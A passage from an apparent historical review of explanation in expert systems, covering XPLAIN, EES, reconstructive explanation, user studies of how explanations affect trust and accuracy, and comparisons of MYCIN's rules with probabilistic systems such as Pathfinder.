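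XPLAIN's justifications were faithful in a different sense from MYCIN's traces. They gave the actual reason a step was in the program, because the automatic programmer had used the principle they cited to write the code. The finished advisor didn't reason about heart rhythms when it calculated a patient's dose. If someone changed the principle and ran the automatic programmer again, both the advice and the justification would change. Errors in the medical facts would also make both wrong.

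### Explainable Expert Systems and its requirements

Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California extended this approach in the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework. In the final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris illustrates the framework with an advisor that suggests improvements to LISP programs. `setq` stores a value in a simple variable, while `setf` can also store one in many other places. A conventional system might contain only the rule "replace `setq` with `setf`".

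EES derived this advice from the goal of making a program easier to maintain. By its definition, a change improves maintainability if it replaces a command with a more general one. EES found that replacing `setq` with `setf` fitted this definition, and recorded each step of the derivation. When a user asked why the change would help, EES could answer that `setf` has a more general use. If the user then asked what one of its terms meant and replied "Huh?" to the definition, EES tried giving examples.

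Moore and Paris, who worked on EES, listed nine requirements for an explanation facility. Fidelity came first, since users could not otherwise trust the explanations. The others were that the facility should:

- draw on several kinds of knowledge, including definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of the case
- organise its explanations in the way people do
- answer follow-up questions
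- have more than one way to answer a question
- take account of the user and the conversation so far
- accept new types of question
- work in different subject areas
- improve with experience

MYCIN's trace did well on fidelity but poorly on several other requirements. None of the nine requirements limits how much work an explanation adds to development or how much it slows the system. Swartout and Moore proposed a list in 1993 that covered both. It said explanation should add little to the work of building a system, or make up for that work by making another task easier, and should not make the system run less efficiently. XPLAIN had an advantage in efficiency because it wrote the advisor once, before any physician used it.

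The work of building a system was a bigger problem. EES required its users to write down general principles, facts and definitions before they had a working system. Paris argues that this made systems easier to maintain, since a builder could change one fact and derive the program again. But her report describes only demonstration-size systems, including prototypes for diagnosing faults in computer networks and for assisting heart specialists in intensive care. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998) observe that developers were slow to adopt frameworks like EES. They suggest that developers found the extra knowledge a burden to supply and could not see how it helped the system reason.

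### Reconstructing an explanation afterwards

Michael Wick and William Thompson treated explanation as a problem in its own right. They did not change the expert system, but built a second system to do the explaining. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning substantially and add information that the expert system never used.

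After the expert system had finished, their explainer, Rex, took the data and the conclusion and searched its own knowledge of the subject for a chain of causes that connected them. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the expert system's steps the line of reasoning and the new chain the line of explanation. The two could differ, so if the expert system's method was too complicated for a user, the explainer could present a simpler one that led to the same conclusion.

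Davis thought that the need to explain limited which methods a builder could use. A reconstructive explainer could remove this limit, as Kim and Lee's translator does for a language model.

This approach requires a second body of knowledge and a second round of reasoning. Barzilay and colleagues object that much of this work repeats what the expert system has already done. They tried a compromise in the Security Assistant, a program that recommends ways to protect a computer system. An engineer designed a separate, simpler model of computer security for use in explanations, and the expert system filled it in as it reasoned, so the program didn't need to solve the problem again.

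The simpler model used for explanations loses some detail. In the expert system, the statement that a defence prevents some damage has five parts, including where the defence is and where it works. In the simpler model, the statement has only two parts, the defence and the damage.

| Approach | Knowledge to add | Work to build | What the explanation is faithful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEOMYCIN | General strategies and the relations between medical concepts | Recover the purpose of existing rules and reorganise them | The steps and strategy of the consultation |
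| XPLAIN and EES | Facts, principles and definitions behind the rules | Write these down first, and build a program that derives the system from them | The reasons each step is in the program |
| Reconstructive explanation | A separate body of knowledge for explaining | Build a second problem-solver but leave the first unchanged | The data and conclusion, but not necessarily the steps between them |
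| Security Assistant | A simpler model of the subject | Design the model and connect it to the expert system | A simplified version of the system's reasoning |

The descriptions of these systems give no comparable figures for development time or accuracy, so we can't estimate the size of any capability tax from them. But they show that builders could often avoid restricting how a system solved problems if they were willing to write down more knowledge or give up some faithfulness.

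### Do users need the real reasoning?

Reconstructive explanation doesn't meet Moore and Paris's fidelity requirement because it doesn't build its text from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem. In Davis's demonstration with the missing rule, for example, a reconstructive explainer might have found a plausible medical argument for the doubtful diagnosis, and the expert might have accepted it.

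Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, reply that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. Wick says the same of XPLAIN, whose explanations he considers excellent but best suited to engineers. On this view, engineers can keep the trace while users get an account that supports the conclusion. Wick compares this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge.

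Researchers moved somewhat closer to Wick's view. He reports that people at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system, but most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed that it was. They endorsed reconstruction more cautiously, as a way to answer certain questions for some kinds of user.

Wick and Thompson are right that users need more than a trace, as the tetracycline rule shows, but that doesn't mean users can do without faithfulness. A sound medical argument can help a physician decide whether to give a drug to this patient, even if the program never used it, but it is much weaker evidence that the program will be right about the next patient. Swartout wanted explanations to help users notice when a program was working beyond its expertise, which an argument the program never used can easily hide. The comparison with human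 experts is a weak defense of such arguments, since people can also be wrong when they reconstruct how they reached a decision.

Reconstruction can still be a useful check. Wick suggests that a system could become more confident in a hypothesis if several separate methods support it, and that a failed attempt to justify a learned rule could reveal an exception to it. This doesn't work if the explainer can find a plausible argument for any conclusion, because its success is then no evidence that the conclusion is right.

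## What did users do with the explanations?

Wick and Thompson's claim that users don't need a program's real reasoning is partly about how people behave, so researchers can test it. MYCIN's builders never tested it, and physicians never used MYCIN routinely with patients. The team relied on their intuitions, conceding in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a clinic.

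Later researchers asked people what they wanted, counted the explanations they opened, and measured how their decisions changed. The results don't always match. In one experiment, the explanations that people found useful were different from the ones that improved their judgement.

### What physicians asked for

In August 1980, Stanford ran a two-day course on AI in medicine for local physicians. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians in connection with the course. Of these, 85 had registered for it and received the questionnaire about a month beforehand. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians, none of whom signed up for the course.

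The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation system should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

| A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
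| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The survey doesn't show that physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy, even though explanation came first of the 15 statements. The two statements about accuracy required a system to be perfect, and physicians who rejected them were accepting that a system, like a colleague, would sometimes be wrong. Physicians weren't asked whether a system should be as accurate as a specialist, so we can't tell how much accuracy they would have given up to get an explanation.

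The statement about explanation didn't mention truth either. Teach and Shortliffe then recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". A reconstructive explainer could meet that standard as well as a faithful trace could, and perhaps better.

The sample was also unusual. More than half of these physicians had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and the rest had ties to the university where MYCIN was built. Of the 149 physicians in the random sample, 59% did not return the questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, but in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey would give markedly different results. The caution in the footnote seems better justified. However, physicians who had registered for the course expected computers to do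 more good than the others did, but did not differ in what they demanded of them, so it is less likely that explanation ranked first only because of enthusiasts.

Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their average rating across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the order of the demands stayed the same. The course was taught by researchers who were building such systems, so it may have encouraged physicians to want what the researchers were working on.

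A smaller survey asked clinicians what kind of explanation they wanted. Shankar, Tu and Musen, in *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, describe a program that recommends treatment for high blood pressure by applying published medical guidelines. Most of the 58 primary care professionals they surveyed wanted to see at least the rules behind a recommendation. Nearly half also wanted the relevant part of the guideline, and a third wanted the rules, the guideline and references to the medical literature. These users wanted a trace, and many wanted a justification with it, although Wick thought that traces suited engineers much better than users. The program's rules came from guidelines written for clinicians, so they were probably easier to follow than MYCIN's rules, which had hidden screening conditions.

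### What people opened

People can say in a survey that they want explanations without having to take time from their work to read them. The best evidence would be records from systems in daily use, but these are scarce. ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN, helped physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic plan chemotherapy from May 1981. The screen automatically displayed a brief justification when a physician moved the cursor to a recommended dose, so the team had no requests for explanations to count.

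The team did record physicians' complaints that ONCOCIN interrupted them with extra questions and made them justify even small changes to its recommended doses. Some physicians also asked whether it could print a note of the patient's visit, and adding this feature immediately made the program more attractive. None of the changes the team describes concerned ONCOCIN's own explanations. Physicians may have been satisfied with these explanations, or they may not have read them.

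Most counts therefore come from experiments. In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal (1993) complained that everyone since MYCIN had assumed that explanations were needed, without evidence that people used or benefited from them. In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts used a financial analysis program that offered two kinds of explanation. Feedback explanations came after a recommendation and explained the reasons for it. Feedforward explanations came earlier, while the user was entering or studying the data, and described in general how the pieces of information were related.

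Dhaliwal's users used feedback explanations significantly more. They also preferred "how" explanations, which trace the program's steps, and "why" explanations, which justify its conclusions, to explanations of its overall strategy. (MYCIN's WHY command instead explained why the program was asking a question.) NEOMYCIN's builders had worked hard to make strategy explicit, mainly for students, but Dhaliwal's users asked about it least.

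People opened the most explanations when they partly agreed with the program, and the fewest when they agreed with it almost completely or hardly at all. Presumably users who agree see nothing to check, and those who disagree about everything have given up on the program. If so, explanations are least likely to help users catch a mistake they share with the program.

Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, recorded what people said as they worked with another financial program to learn why they opened explanations. They mostly did so when something in the program's output looked wrong or surprising. Gregor and Benbasat's review of the research, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, added that people also use explanations when they want to learn or need a particular fact to carry on with a problem. It concluded that people won't use an explanation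 if getting it takes too much effort.

*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) directly tested whether the effort of reaching explanations affects their use. It compared two versions of a financial program with the same information, one presenting explanations as ordinary text and the other through links. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. With links, both groups requested more of the "deep" explanations, which gave the knowledge behind the program's advice, and made more accurate decisions. Since the content was the same, low use of explanations doesn't prove that people have no interest in them, because they may find them awkward to reach.

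Experts and novices also asked for different kinds of explanation. In Mao's study, experts requested a much higher proportion of "how" explanations than novices did, and a lower proportion of the other two types. There was a similar difference in an experiment where 146 insolvency professionals used a fully working expert system on a complex case. The 82 junior and senior staff made more use of feedforward explanations and of basic facts and definitions, while the 64 managers and partners made more use of feedback explanations and of explanations of procedure.

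These results fit Davis's view that replaying a program's steps helps people only if the steps already make sense to them. Experts often know the reasons for a rule and mainly need to see how the program used it. A trace can therefore help some of the people a system advises, as well as the engineers who maintain it.

Users also opened more explanations when a problem required them to contribute to the solution, especially if they had explored the explanations during an earlier, guided stage. Gregor found this in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, a study of 41 users of a personal financial planning system already in service. Users who opened more explanations also solved problems better. That doesn't prove that the explanations helped, because a careful user might both read more and make fewer mistakes.

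### What explanations did to decisions

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system and saw three types of explanation: a trace, a justification and an account of strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

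This supports Clancey's complaint that a trace leaves out what people need to believe a rule. But the experiment measured whether users believed the system's conclusions, not whether they could tell when those conclusions were correct. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation for bad advice could do the most harm in those fields.

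Dhaliwal measured both the accuracy of users' judgements and how useful they rated the explanations. Using feedback explanations more improved users' accuracy but didn't raise their ratings. Greater use of feedforward explanations went with higher ratings but had no effect on accuracy. Users' ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

The most detailed test in medicine used a program that calculates probabilities, a kind Davis had thought unsuitable for explanation. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (Elsaesser, 1987) had already reported that automatic explanations of such calculations improved untrained users' understanding. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1992) then tested whether explanations improved diagnoses.

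Their program, INSITE, explained the conclusions of a Bayesian network, which represents a subject as variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The experiment used ALARM, a network of 37 variables that diagnosed emergencies during surgery. INSITE analysed the network to find which observations had most influenced a diagnosis, which ones conflicted with it, and the chain of causes and effects through which each had affected it.

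Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each worked through ten cases. For each case, they wrote their own list of possible diagnoses, consulted ALARM, and then wrote a second list. They saw INSITE's explanations for half of the cases, which produced 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

| Change after consulting ALARM | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
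| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| At least one new wrong diagnosis appeared | 7 | 1 |
| The user acted more confidently, in a specialist's judgement | 19 | 31 |
| The user acted less confidently, in a specialist's judgement | 10 | 4 |

Explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses. They did little to help people remove wrong diagnoses already on the list, and the share of these shrank in 16 assessments with explanations and 13 without. Users found the presentation clearer with explanations but no more helpful, which fits Dhaliwal's finding that people are poor judges of what helps them. INSITE's explanations required significantly more computing, and Suermondt and Cooper wondered whether clinicians would think them worth the wait.

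The results are less certain than they look, because Suermondt and Cooper treated the 130 assessments as independent in their statistical tests, although they came from only 13 people. More importantly, they chose only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, because they didn't want to mislead the participants. In this experiment, becoming more accurate was therefore almost the same as agreeing more with the computer. Suermondt and Cooper say this explicitly, and they list as an open question whether explanations would create false confidence when the computer was wrong.

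### When the advice is wrong

More agreement can be a benefit, because people sometimes ignore good advice. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes earlier experiments in which students ignored good advice from a computer even when they could see it outperforming them and were paid for their results. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe) lists persuading users to accept unexpected advice as one function of a good explanation. The insolvency professionals followed their system's recommendations more when it could explain them, and the experts who used the most feedback explanations followed the recommendations most.

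Whether agreement is good depends on whether the advice is correct. Campagner and colleagues (2026) give one formula for the share of all tasks on which the user and the system agree, and another for the share of correct advice that the user follows. A researcher also needs to know how often users follow incorrect advice.

Suppose that a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. In this invented example, its users follow its advice more often when it comes with explanations:

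| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Incorrect advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 19 |
| Correct final answers (out of 100) | 72 | 77 |

The users become more accurate, but they can no longer tell good advice from bad and now follow 95% of both. They would get 80 answers right by accepting everything, so checking the advice now wastes their time. If the system's accuracy fell to 50%, following its advice at the same rate would give them 50 correct answers. These explanations would look successful in an experiment that measured only agreement, or in one that used only correct advice.

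*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) reports an experiment in which 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system every time it gave incorrect advice. Compared with those who disagreed at least once, these 36 made less mental effort, remembered less of the material and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

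The look of an explanation can encourage this. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga gave advice to 84 people, who considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser even when both gave the same arguments. People also thought a problem was easier when they believed the advice came from an expert system and saw it set out as if-then rules. MYCIN displayed its reasoning as rules because that form was faithful to the program, but the form may also suggest to users that somebody has already dealt with the hard part of the problem.

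Expressions of confidence have a similar effect. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected a computer's diagnosis of problems in a network. The more confident the computer appeared, the less evidence people looked at before deciding, and the more likely they were to accept its diagnosis, including when it was wrong.

Gönül and colleagues found that confident wording also makes explanations more persuasive. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast for the next period and an explanation. All students received the same forecasts, but the explanations varied in length and confidence. The researchers measured how far each student's own forecast was from the one provided. Students stayed closer to the forecast ranges when the explanations were long and confident.

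### Did it matter whether the explanation was true?

None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same advice. Ye and Johnson varied the type of explanation, Mao varied how easily people could access it, and Suermondt and Cooper varied whether people had one at all. A simulated system like Ye and Johnson's may not do any real reasoning for an explanation to match.

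Gönül and colleagues came closest to testing whether persuasive explanations are accurate, though they didn't intend to. They gave some students a forecast with a confident explanation and others the same forecast with a hesitant one. The two explanations could hardly both have given the right impression of how reliable the forecast was. The confident one was still more persuasive, so an explanation's persuasiveness tells us little about its accuracy.

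A direct test would give users advice that is sometimes wrong. Some users would see how the system reached each answer, and others would see a plausible argument that supports the same answer but that the system did not use. If faithfulness helps users, the first group should reject more of the wrong advice while still following the right advice. If the groups did equally well, the result would be consistent with Wick and Thompson's position.

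Simpler comparisons are also uncommon. According to *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025), only one earlier user study of the standard displays for Bayesian networks had measured both how well people understood different types of explanation and what they thought of them. Dhaliwal's results show why researchers should measure both.

Suermondt and Cooper found a hint that faithfulness can help. Users judged ALARM's model of the case too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without, although the model was the same. INSITE drew its explanations from the network itself, so users could see how many possibilities the network left out. Swartout wanted explanations to provide this kind of warning. A reconstructive explainer with its own, richer medical knowledge might have hidden those gaps. However, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the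 experiment included no wrong diagnoses for these more critical users to reject.

A user has to read a faithful explanation to benefit from it in this way. The 36 people who accepted all the incorrect advice in Dijkstra's study would probably have accepted it whether the explanation was true or false. A faithful explanation can help users like them only if someone else reads it and corrects the system, as the expert did in Davis's demonstration with the missing rule.

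## Did explainable reasoning make expert systems less accurate?

Davis accepted that wanting MYCIN to explain its reasoning limited the choice of methods. This limit made MYCIN less accurate only if one of the methods he gave up would have worked better. The main candidate was probability, which medical programs had used since the 1960s.

### The programs that came before rules

These early programs used Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. For each disease, a program multiplied the disease's overall frequency by the probability of each of the patient's findings in people with that disease. It then scaled the results to add up to 100%.

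*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) calls this the simple-Bayes model. It assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, having one finding doesn't change the probability of having another. With ten yes-or-no findings, a program that assumes independence needs only ten probabilities per disease, instead of probabilities for 1,024 combinations of findings.

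Most of these programs did well in tests, and several beat experienced physicians. The best known came from the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972) reports that the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

Researchers in medical AI turned away from probability partly because of Gorry's 1973 essay. Gorry's group at MIT had built a program that gave advice on sudden kidney failure by weighing the probability of each outcome against how good or bad it would be. It made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. In passages quoted in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Gorry also argued that experts could not improve a program directly unless it showed them its facts and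 steps in terms they understood. Gorry wasn't proposing to give up accuracy for explanation. If the argument is right, an explainable program should become more accurate over time, because experts can correct it.

The other reason was distrust of the independence assumption. If two findings usually occur together, a simple-Bayes program counts nearly the same evidence twice. Critics pointed out that the successful programs covered small, unrealistic sets of diseases, and they expected the errors to become unacceptable in larger sets. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1978 study that supported the critics. As the number of findings grew, the study's simple-Bayes program became significantly less accurate, and the investigators traced the decline to findings that were not independent.

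### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN's best result came from a test that Yu and colleagues reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten patients with meningitis. One plan came from MYCIN and five came from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty. A fellow, a resident and a medical student each supplied one, and the last was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged every plan without knowing its source.

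The judges found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Each source received 80 judgments, and MYCIN got only two more favorable ones than the best specialist, so it would be fairer to call the result a tie with the specialists than a win.

The tie shows that readable rules did not keep MYCIN far below human experts on these cases. But no probability program was given the same test, so Yu's result doesn't show whether MYCIN would have scored higher with a method that was harder to explain.

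### Pathfinder gives up its rules

Pathfinder comes closer to a direct comparison because its builders tried several methods on the same problem. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the program in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It eventually covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 visible features. Even doctors find these diseases hard to diagnose. In one large study of lymphoma, specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases.

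The first version used if-then rules and plain logic. Heckerman and colleagues soon saw that it ignored the uncertainty in the links between features and diseases, but they might have fixed that by adding certainty factors. They abandoned rules because Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the knowledge, was frustrated by questions that did nothing to separate the diseases still under consideration. The program asked these questions because it worked through its rules in a fixed order, as MYCIN did. A fixed order also makes it easy to say which rule prompted a question.

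The next version drew on Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each finding lends some support to a hypothesis and leaves the rest uncommitted. Nathwani was satisfied with its accuracy. The team then noticed that they could read the numbers he had given them as probabilities, and switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, recalls that after a few cases Nathwani said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

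The team had not expected this, since they shared the usual doubts about assuming independence. They spent the next two years working out why simple Bayes had done better.

### One calculation in two forms

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. One finding is five times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, and a second finding is twice as likely. If the findings are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by 5 and then by 2 for a patient with both, giving odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%.

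Certainty factors give the same evidence a different scale. Heckerman showed that a likelihood ratio above 1, such as the 5 or the 2 here, corresponds to a certainty factor by this formula:

certainty factor = (ratio − 1) / ratio

The two findings therefore have certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.5. MYCIN's rule for combining them gives 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. The formula gives the same value for a ratio of 10, so the two methods combine the evidence identically. But the 0.9 measures only how far the evidence should shift belief. If just 1% of patients had the disease, the certainty factor would still be 0.9, while the probability would be about 9%.

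Certainty factors therefore still relied on the independence assumption. As Heckerman and colleagues put it, they "merely obscured" it. Certainty factors also required findings to be independent among patients *without* the disease, which is harder to satisfy because those patients are a mixture of people with various other diseases.

Heckerman's example of the damage has three equally common diseases and a series of findings. Each finding has a probability of 0.8 in disease A, 0.6 in disease B and 0.2 in disease C. After ten such findings, the calculations come out as follows:

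| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 95% | 5% | About 0% |
| Separate odds for each disease, then scaled to 100% | 57% | 43% | About 0% |

Simple Bayes compares A with B directly, and every finding favours A. The other method, which Heckerman calls odds-likelihood, compares B with the average of A and C, which is 0.5, so each finding counts slightly in favour of B. By the tenth finding, A is at 99.8% and B is at 76%. These add up to far more than 100%, so the program has to scale them down.

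A rule is easy to read on its own because it is supposed to hold whatever else is true, but Heckerman and colleagues also found that this assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a system might have a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is evidence for appendicitis with a certainty factor of 0.7. A patient with vaginal bleeding may have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, which also causes peritonitis. The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule raises the certainty of appendicitis. But appendicitis has become less likely, because the pregnancy would account for the peritonitis.

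This is the best argument that MYCIN's style of explanation limited its accuracy. Someone could fix the rule by adding a condition about ectopic pregnancy, but they would have to add one for every other cause of peritonitis too. The rule would then be more accurate but harder to read.

### Three methods on the same cases

Some researchers argued at workshops in the 1980s that the choice of method made little difference in a large, real system. Heckerman tested this on difficult cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathology resident recorded the features visible in each case, and Heckerman used the same expert probabilities in three methods of calculating how likely each disease was. Nathwani saw the three results in random order and rated how well each matched his own beliefs, from 0 to 10. Heckerman started with 26 cases but dropped two because Nathwani found the lists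 of features confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a score of zero.

Heckerman also estimated how much harm each method's mistakes would do. He asked Nathwani to imagine having each disease and receiving each wrong diagnosis, and to say what risk of immediate death he would accept to escape that situation. Heckerman measured this risk in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. A method's expected loss was how much worse off its diagnosis would leave the patient than the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's own probabilities.

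| Method | Average rating | Matched the reference diagnosis | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 micromorts |

Heckerman suspected that the Dempster–Shafer method did so badly largely because it couldn't use evidence against a disease. A finding that ruled out a disease left the support for that disease unchanged. Using this method instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to accepting an extra 1% risk of death. Yet Nathwani had been content with a Dempster–Shafer version of Pathfinder until he saw something better, which suggests that an expert's satisfaction is not a reliable way to judge a program.

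The result for certainty factors is much less clear. The experiment used odds-likelihood in their place because it combines evidence in an equivalent way. Odds-likelihood matched the reference diagnosis as often as simple Bayes did, with the same expected loss. The two methods differed only in the ratings they received, and that difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Nathwani preferred odds-likelihood in 5 of the 24 cases. Odds-likelihood flattens the differences between diseases, which seems to have partly offset the double counting of related findings.

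Heckerman and colleagues later summarised this study as showing that simple Bayes was more accurate than the certainty-factor model. That goes further than the experiment, which tested one piece of the model's arithmetic, using probabilities that an expert had supplied, and included no chains of rules. Certainty factors might have done worse in practice, since they require an expert to estimate how strongly a finding points to a disease. Nathwani kept insisting that he was more reliable at estimating how often a disease produces a finding. Bayes' theorem converts estimates of that kind into the probability of the disease given the finding.

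### Questions that pathologists could follow

Once it used probabilities, Pathfinder no longer had to ask its questions in a fixed order. For each feature the pathologist had not yet reported, it calculated how much knowing that feature would improve the patient's expected outcome and subtracted the cost of observing it. It then recommended the features with the highest scores. It looked only one question ahead because checking every possible sequence would have taken far too long.

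Nathwani was almost always impressed by these questions. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that other users found the early versions' behaviour confusing or counterintuitive. The program weighed every individual disease against every other, while pathologists thought about groups of similar diseases and liked to settle one part of the problem before moving to the next.

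The team responded by changing how the program reasoned, work they had begun by 1986. *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1986) describes an effort to make Pathfinder's choice of questions easier to explain. The team collected the disease groupings that pathologists used and let the program reason about whole groups. By 1989 a user could switch between several ways of grouping the diseases. *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1989) presents this as an answer to critics who called such programs "inflexible and unnatural". Because the groups actually guided the choice of questions, an explanation in terms of groups could still be faithful.

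These groupings could plausibly have made the program perform worse. Suppose the most informative feature would single out one benign disease and one malignant disease from all the rest. A program that first has to settle whether the disease is benign or malignant might delay asking about that feature, and so need more questions to reach the same diagnosis. The *Update* describes the groupings as an improvement in clarity and reports no figures for extra questions or lost accuracy.

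Pathfinder could also justify a recommended question with a bar chart. In one consultation, the two leading possibilities were early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of the lymph node, and the program recommended looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The chart showed how each possible answer would change the relative probabilities of the two diseases, and it listed the cost of looking as negligible. A pathologist could read the chart at a glance, but it was only partly faithful, because the score behind the recommendation also took account of other diseases and of how serious each misdiagnosis would be.

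### What the 53-case evaluation measured

The numbers most often cited for Pathfinder come from a later study, Heckerman and Nathwani's *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1991). It compared two probabilistic versions of the system, so it doesn't show how rules compare with probability. Pathfinder 1 used simple Bayes, while Pathfinder 2 used a Bayesian network to represent dependencies between features. A community pathologist entered the features for 53 referred cases into both, and Nathwani again rated the results without knowing which version had produced them.

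| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Expected loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Matched the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Time to build | About 48 hours | About 85 hours |

The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The difference in losses is less certain (p = 0.08) because both versions had a loss of zero in most cases, so a few bad mistakes determined the averages. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, which makes the better version worth about $6,000 per case. At that rate, the extra building time would have paid for itself after three cases.

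Heckerman and Nathwani then looked at why the scores differed. Pathfinder 2 had a clearly higher rating in 12 cases, and the pathologist had reported features that depended on one another in only three of these. In five, the network helped indirectly, because building it meant asking Nathwani about one feature in the light of another, such as the colour of a cell given its type, and he gave better probabilities when asked that way. In two cases, Nathwani knew more than before. He had told the team that certain clusters of cells never appeared in most diseases, but then noticed them in unexpected places during an earlier evaluation and spent a year watching for them.

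Heckerman and Nathwani also claim to have strong evidence that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert. This claim seems too strong, because Nathwani's own judgement was the standard, so the program could not have scored higher than he did. He had also supplied the program's probabilities. The study shows that Pathfinder 2 nearly always reached the conclusion he would have reached from the same list of features. That is valuable to a general pathologist, but the study didn't measure how often either Nathwani or the program was right.

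### How much of the difference was due to explanation?

None of these studies compared two systems that differed only in whether they had to explain themselves, so we can't use them to calculate how much that requirement limits what a system can do. When Pathfinder moved from rules to probability, its handling of uncertainty, its way of choosing questions and its explanations all changed. Heckerman's 24-case comparison used the same knowledge for all three methods, but none of them had to explain anything. In the 53-case study, the knowledge improved along with the model.

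The early history is also hard to interpret. De Dombal's program and MYCIN each did at least as well as specialists, but one diagnosed abdominal pain and the other prescribed drugs for meningitis, and researchers scored them differently.

The comparisons do support the narrower conclusion that self-contained rules are a poor way to represent evidence that interacts, as the peritonitis example shows. A builder who insists on such rules to keep the trace readable will either accept some errors or write much longer rules. This is a drawback of one form of explanation. Bayesian networks can represent the interaction, and a program such as INSITE can still explain their conclusions.

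Pathologists did not insist on a rule trace. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder, in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

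## Why did explainable expert systems stall?

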